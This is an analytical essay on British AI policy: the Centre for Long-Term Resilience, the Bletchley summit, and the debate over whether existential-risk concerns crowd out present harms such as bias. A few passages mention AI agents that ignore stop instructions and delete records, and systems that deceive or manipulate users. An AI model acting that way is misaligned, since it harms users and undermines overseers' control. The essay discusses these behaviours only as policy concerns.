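| Longer-term deployment and diffusion | Job losses, discrimination, unreliable information, geopolitical instability, concentration of wealth and power | Medical AI that misses illness in under-served patients |

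Misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its designers intended, shares a row with privacy, and there is no separate category for existential risk. Janjeva and colleagues wrote that public attention had recently gravitated towards existential risks, and that it was often more constructive to classify risks in other ways. They added that present-day harms "remain largely unaddressed". They urged policymakers to learn from people whom AI had directly harmed, such as platform workers, artists and the school students whose exam grades an algorithm had marked down, and suggested using the summit to bring them in. They also complained that AI developers had long preferred forecasting future risks to "policy proposals which could have transformative potential today", and most signatories of the open letter would have agreed.

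However, Janjeva and colleagues did not try to measure risks against one another, so they avoided the hardest part of the dispute. They also placed discrimination under longer-term diffusion while acknowledging that it was already causing harm, and a hurried official could easily misread that placement.

### One measure for both concerns

Janjeva and colleagues' proposal on incidents shows how a single policy could serve both sides. They wanted the government to collect and analyse cases in which AI goes wrong, whether through accident or misuse. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, used its benefits model to predict whether a new claim was fraudulent or incorrect. If it wrongly flagged one ethnic group twice as often as others, each claimant would see only a late payment and each caseworker only an occasional mistake. Somebody would have to compare hundreds of reports to find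 the pattern.

Suppose that a company's AI agent ignores an instruction to stop and deletes a customer's records. The company may treat this as a glitch, but if ten others report the same behaviour from agents built on the same model, the fault is probably in the model. The government needs much the same things for both cases: rules on who must report, a common form, and a team that can interpret the reports and question the developer.

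CLTR later developed the idea into a full proposal for an AI incident reporting system. According to Government Technology's *Government needs AI incident reporting system, says think tank*, CLTR warned that without such a system the science department could miss bias in large models, misaligned agents and public services that wrongly cut off people's benefits. UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents* also lists harm from AI companions and therapists.

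Using the same reporting system does not settle whose problems come first. Shaffer Shane, who wrote the proposal for CLTR, suggested starting with the gap that stakeholders considered most urgent, so the priorities depend heavily on whom the department counts as a stakeholder. If only developers can file reports, the benefit claimants will not appear in them. Reports also let people learn only from things that have already gone wrong. This suits present harms well, but it helps to prevent extinction only if smaller failures give some warning.

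### Whittlestone's worry and the communiqué

Whittlestone conceded a good deal to the critics in September 2023, telling TIME that, as someone who had mostly focused on extreme risks, she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far". She thought British policymakers showed too little interest in more diffuse harms, such as inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power. She acknowledged sometimes facing trade-offs between present and future dangers, but thought many of the solutions were the same, such as more oversight and more scrutiny of technology companies. She wanted the summit to produce something firmer than "pinky promises from companies", and had encouraged officials to involve experts in AI ethics.

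On 1 November, the first day of the summit, CLTR signed a stronger statement, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. The twelve signatories also included the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now and the Algorithmic Justice League. They asked governments to prioritise regulation, starting with proper enforcement of existing law, followed by independent testing, legal liability, redress and new powers for regulators to impose sanctions. They warned against treating AI safety as a purely scientific matter for the laboratory and against letting companies assess themselves. They also admitted that few civil society groups had been invited, and that they could not speak for everyone affected by AI.

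This was quite different from Sunak's policy of not rushing to regulate. CLTR depends on good relations with officials, so it took some risk in criticising the government at its own summit, although signing a joint statement takes little effort and the wording is usually a compromise. AI Now was willing to sign alongside a think tank that specialised in extreme risks. The two organisations were closer to each other than to the prime minister on whether rules should be binding.

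### The gap between CLTR's words and its work

Critics can accept all of this and still object that CLTR's language is broader than its work. Founders Pledge describes CLTR as a specialist in extreme risks and lists extreme AI risks first among CLTR's priorities. Jess Whittlestone's profile at GovAI, a research centre where she is an affiliate, features one paper on regulating frontier AI and another on testing models for extreme risks. Tallinn, whose fund was CLTR's largest known early backer, also helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so his main reason for funding CLTR is unlikely to be work on present harms such as unfair dismissal.

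CLTR's later projects show the same pattern. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* describes a September 2025 CLTR report on whether Britain was ready for AI-related security incidents, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. When CLTR collected incidents itself in 2026, it looked for AI systems that disobeyed or deceived their users rather than for biased decisions about benefits or jobs. Some of those systems had done real damage, so the study did concern present harms, but they were the ones most relevant to losing control of AI.

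There is nothing improper about specialising, and nobody accuses the TUC of crowding out biosecurity by concentrating on workers. The critics have a better argument about access. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience says it sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks, with input from its AI and biosecurity staff, and briefed Labour representatives on how government should manage risk. It could use such opportunities to raise biased decisions about benefits as easily as runaway AI. But officials would then be hearing about those decisions from specialists in catastrophe, while unions and claimants with first-hand knowledge of them were still asking to be included.

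## Evidence on the two disputes

A think tank can brief officials for years without changing a decision, so CLTR's workshops and commentaries do not prove that it shaped policy. The open letter to Sunak also does not prove that anyone lost protection because ministers took up frontier AI. Better evidence exists on both points, but much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

### What CLTR's supporters credit it with

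Founders Pledge made the most specific claims. It said in its profile for donors that the Ministry of Defence had adopted many of CLTR's recommendations in its AI strategy, and that the 2023 Biological Security Strategy "relied on CLTR's expertise and network". The longer horizon in the National Security Risk Assessment was five years instead of two. Founders Pledge also gave CLTR some of the credit for a new exercise on chronic risks, which build up slowly.

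These claims are believable. A few officials write such documents over many months, and an outsider who brings them usable text can change a paragraph or a planning horizon. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) says it gives the government "extra hands", which fits this kind of work. But Founders Pledge did not try to estimate what the documents would have said without CLTR. Because of Covid-19, many people in Whitehall already had their own reasons to want a longer horizon and a stronger biosecurity strategy.

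Donors who want to change government policy look for groups that seem able to do it, so a think tank funded by donations has a reason to present its record favourably. Open Philanthropy's promise of matching funds in August 2024 strengthened that incentive. Three months later, CLTR announced its 2023 annual report in a note reproduced on the Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report* page. CLTR called 2023 "a pivotal year" and included a fundraising address. It said that Britain had become a world leader in AI safety but did not say how much it had contributed to this.

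Founders Pledge's profile of the Centre mentioned the Bletchley summit only as a reason why British policy matters to the rest of the world. The profile came out two months after Sunak announced the summit, when a claim that the Centre had inspired it would have impressed donors far more than anything about the National Security Risk Assessment. The omission is decent evidence that Founders Pledge knew of no such claim.

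### Why Sunak changed course

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different explanation that mentions neither CLTR nor effective altruism. Two people with knowledge of Sunak's May 2023 meeting with the three company heads told the magazine that it began with polite talk about the British economy. Sunak then surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. He wanted to know why they had signed the declaration on extinction.

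The dates are hard to reconcile because the UK Government says the meeting took place six days before the declaration was published. Sunak may have seen it early, since the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing it, or TIME's sources may have combined two separate memories.

A second difficulty is that, by TIME's account, Sunak used the same meeting to invite the three men to a summit Britain was already planning, and the taskforce was by then a month old. If so, something had worried him before the meeting.

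The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded, organised the declaration, and CLTR was not involved. If the declaration did alarm Sunak, money linked to effective altruism indirectly played some part. But hundreds of researchers signed it, including some of the most respected in the field, and their fears did not depend on grants.

Matt Clifford gave MPs a third explanation six days after the summit, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He traced the summit to the pace of investment and said Sunak had seen "the calm before the storm". OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and Clifford expected 2024's models to cost between ten and a hundred times as much. He said that greater spending reliably produced more capable models, but that nobody could predict what a particular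 model would be able to do, and that companies would then release it to almost anyone.

An official could reach this view without meeting an effective altruist. However, Clifford was defending his own summit, and he told the MPs that he had arrived in the department only ten weeks before, well after Sunak had announced it. His testimony is better evidence of how the government justified the summit than of who first suggested the idea to the prime minister.

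### Access and effect

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had access to government. It had a place at the summit, as did Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center, according to the UK government's list. In spring 2024 it was advising policy teams across the science department on frontier AI regulation, and it took part in a round table with the secretary of state, Michelle Donelan, before the next summit, in Seoul.

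Links like these don't establish that the network influenced policy, because they would also exist if ministers had wanted the policy first and then turned to the network for help. Suppose that Sunak became worried about AI because of ChatGPT and what the company heads told him. His officials would then have looked for people who had studied catastrophic risks from AI. In 2023 there were not many, and a handful of donors had funded much of their work because few other people would. The taskforce would have ended up with the same staff and partners as if the network had pushed for the policy.

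A better test of influence is whether a group got ministers to do something they would not otherwise have done. CLTR fails this test on the largest question, binding rules for AI companies. It asked for them in the civil society communiqué, but Sunak left office in July 2024 without proposing any.

The wider network has a stronger claim to have affected how the government carried out its policy. Jade Leung, who had sat on CLTR's board, joined the taskforce too late to have inspired the summit, but TIME describes her as the chief technology officer of the institute that grew out of the taskforce. People in such jobs help decide which dangers a laboratory tests for. By early 2025 the institute was testing whether models could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, act on their own or manipulate users. Researchers funded by the network had been writing about these dangers for years,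 but any national security official would pick them too, and the institute also employed such officials.

### What warnings of extinction do to public concern

The best experimental evidence on crowding out concerns the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme of Zurich's universities.

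Respondents were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias.

Some readers have taken the experiments to settle the argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary posted on the online forum LessWrong, cites them and concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Emma Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also reads the result narrowly, as evidence about individuals that leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

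The narrow reading of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments is right. They are strong evidence against the idea that headlines about extinction make the public complacent about bias, but they could not test whether Sunak's summit used up time that his officials would have spent on bias. A respondent can be very worried about everything at once, whereas a minister who wants a bill on automated decisions has to compete with every other department for room in the King's Speech, the list of laws that a government plans for the coming session of Parliament.

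### Grants and search traffic

Late in 2023, an AI governance researcher tried to measure the wider effect and posted the results on the effective altruism movement's online forum. The researcher admitted to being closer to the existential risk camp, so the choice of indicators deserves some suspicion, but most are public and anyone can check them.

One indicator was funding from American foundations. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the AI industry, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

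The author also compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for present harms and for the people and groups who campaign on them. For most of these topics, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. More searches for existential risk were associated with somewhat more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and somewhat fewer for copyright. The author called the results weak evidence, and the method assumes that no hidden cause drives both kinds of search, which is not very realistic.

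The grants are stronger evidence than the searches. They make it hard to argue that the critics' funding collapsed in 2023, although foundations often take months to approve a grant and may have decided on some of these before the headlines began. Foundations may also have given more because they feared that the critics were losing the argument. The grants came from American foundations, which do not set priorities in Whitehall.

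### What the government made room for

The UK government did write about present harms before the summit. *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the event, covers societal harms first, ahead of misuse and loss of control, and divides them into the information environment, the labour market, and bias and fairness. On bias, it discusses recruitment, lending and healthcare. It explains that removing race and gender from the training data seldom works, because a model can infer them from names and places, and suggests that discrimination by a model is "a kind of alignment problem". The outside reviewers included Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic of claims about AI, and Paul Christiano, whose ties to Open Philanthropy had been described by The Citizens.

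But because the paper covered only frontier models, it has no heading for biometric surveillance, predictive policing or decisions about benefits. The summit's programme was narrower still, with only one of its four round tables on risk dealing with harms to society such as unfairness and threats to democracy. Clifford told MPs that researchers had opened that session by showing how a model gave less ambitious advice when it had clues that the person asking was working class. He also conceded that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that governments still disagreed about whether bias was a safety question.

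The organisers argued that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation. The University of Southampton paper *After the Summit* (2023) largely accepted this, finding it "not obvious" that the summit had held back cooperation on nearer-term risks. That is a reasonable defence of a two-day meeting, but the government still had to deal with those risks at home. The Institute for Government noted after the summit that much remained to be done on privacy, bias and misinformation.

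The committee's MPs pressed Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared beside Clifford, on this point. Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, asked about a voluntary standard under which public bodies publish how they use algorithms. They had published only six records in more than a year. Clark then asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, and Mian did not know. The committee had recommended a short AI bill, but the King's Speech the day before had not included one. Mian said the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers. "The gap has been on the safety side", he said, which was why the department was investing so heavily there.

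This is the closest thing to direct evidence of crowding out. In the same department, in the same autumn, a new institute for frontier models had £100 million and the prime minister's attention, while the transparency standard had produced only six records. Clark called the frontier work very valuable and wanted the government to pursue it alongside the transparency work.

The order of events weakens the critics' case. The white paper of March 2023 had already put off legislation, and Clark pointed out that it did not even mention the transparency standard. Ministers were neglecting these problems before Sunak took up frontier AI, because they wanted light regulation and growth. The summit may have prolonged the neglect. In November Mian said there were no current plans for legislation, not even for the legal duty on regulators that ministers had expected to add. But a government that disliked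 regulation could have dropped that duty even if it had no concern about existential risk.

A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and told policymakers not to let them distract from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, an academic commentary. But it did not rule out catastrophe, and noted that there might be little warning of one.

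### After Bletchley

If discussion of existential risk had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention when governments lost interest in extinction. The Paris AI summit of February 2025 offers a rough test. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards, and that discussion of current harms was "also notably muted". The summit focused instead on investment, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for France.

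Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote as a member of the AI safety community and was plainly disappointed, so he was not neutral, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the neglect of other people's causes. The Paris summit suggests that both concerns were losing to a third, the race for growth. It is not a clean test, because Donald Trump had just returned to office and the American delegation had come to argue against regulation. Britain refused to sign the final statement, saying it was too vague on global governance and did too little on national security.

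Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against putting extreme risks and societal harms back on one summit agenda, because that would blur both and set their supporters against each other. This advice is hard to reconcile with the hopeful view that the two causes help each other. He wanted extreme risks to have a separate process. Critics could fairly reply that Bletchley had been one, and that no prime minister had ever chaired a summit devoted to societal harms.

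The history of the AI Safety Institute gives the critics more support. In early 2024 the institute had hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research on AI's effects on society, so the turn to frontier AI had created a small place in government for some of the critics' concerns. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber attacks and crimes including fraud and child abuse. In this case the government did openly set bias aside in favour of other dangers. But most of those dangers fall well short of extinction, and fraud and child abuse are present harms.

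Labour, which had replaced Sunak's government in July 2024, had promised binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but no such bill had reached Parliament by the end of 2025. In June 2025 Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which loosened the limits on decisions made entirely by computer while keeping people's right to contest them. So neither the campaigners against automated decisions nor those for control of frontier models had got the law they wanted. By 2026 the institute was still testing frontier models and was paying for CLTR's research on AI systems that act against their users' instructions, so the government still had a body responsible for extreme risks but no longer had one for bias.

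### Sunak, Clifford and Anthropic

In October 2025 Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. The watchdog on former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for them, and he said he would give his pay to charity. Sunak's post at Anthropic and Clifford's later move there leave British policy open to the criticism that it was too close to the AI companies. This is different from the criticism that it was too close to effective altruists, because the two influences would lead to different policies. Many effective altruists wanted the state to be able to stop a dangerous model, while a company would generally prefer a form of cooperation it could withdraw from.

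Britain got the second arrangement. Clifford rejected talk of regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their advantage, telling MPs that the summit had put the burden of testing on a few very large firms and spared small ones. But he acknowledged that the large firms could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

According to TIME's account of the negotiations, in the summer of 2023 the government asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request because they could run the tests they wanted through a chat window, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. They decided to keep the companies friendly rather than risk losing the access they had. This is a documented case of outsiders changing what the government did, and there is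 no equally clear case of CLTR doing so on AI.

The two charges do overlap in Anthropic's case, because a former prime minister advises the AI company and some of the movement's main donors helped to start it. Jaan Tallinn led its first big investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested.
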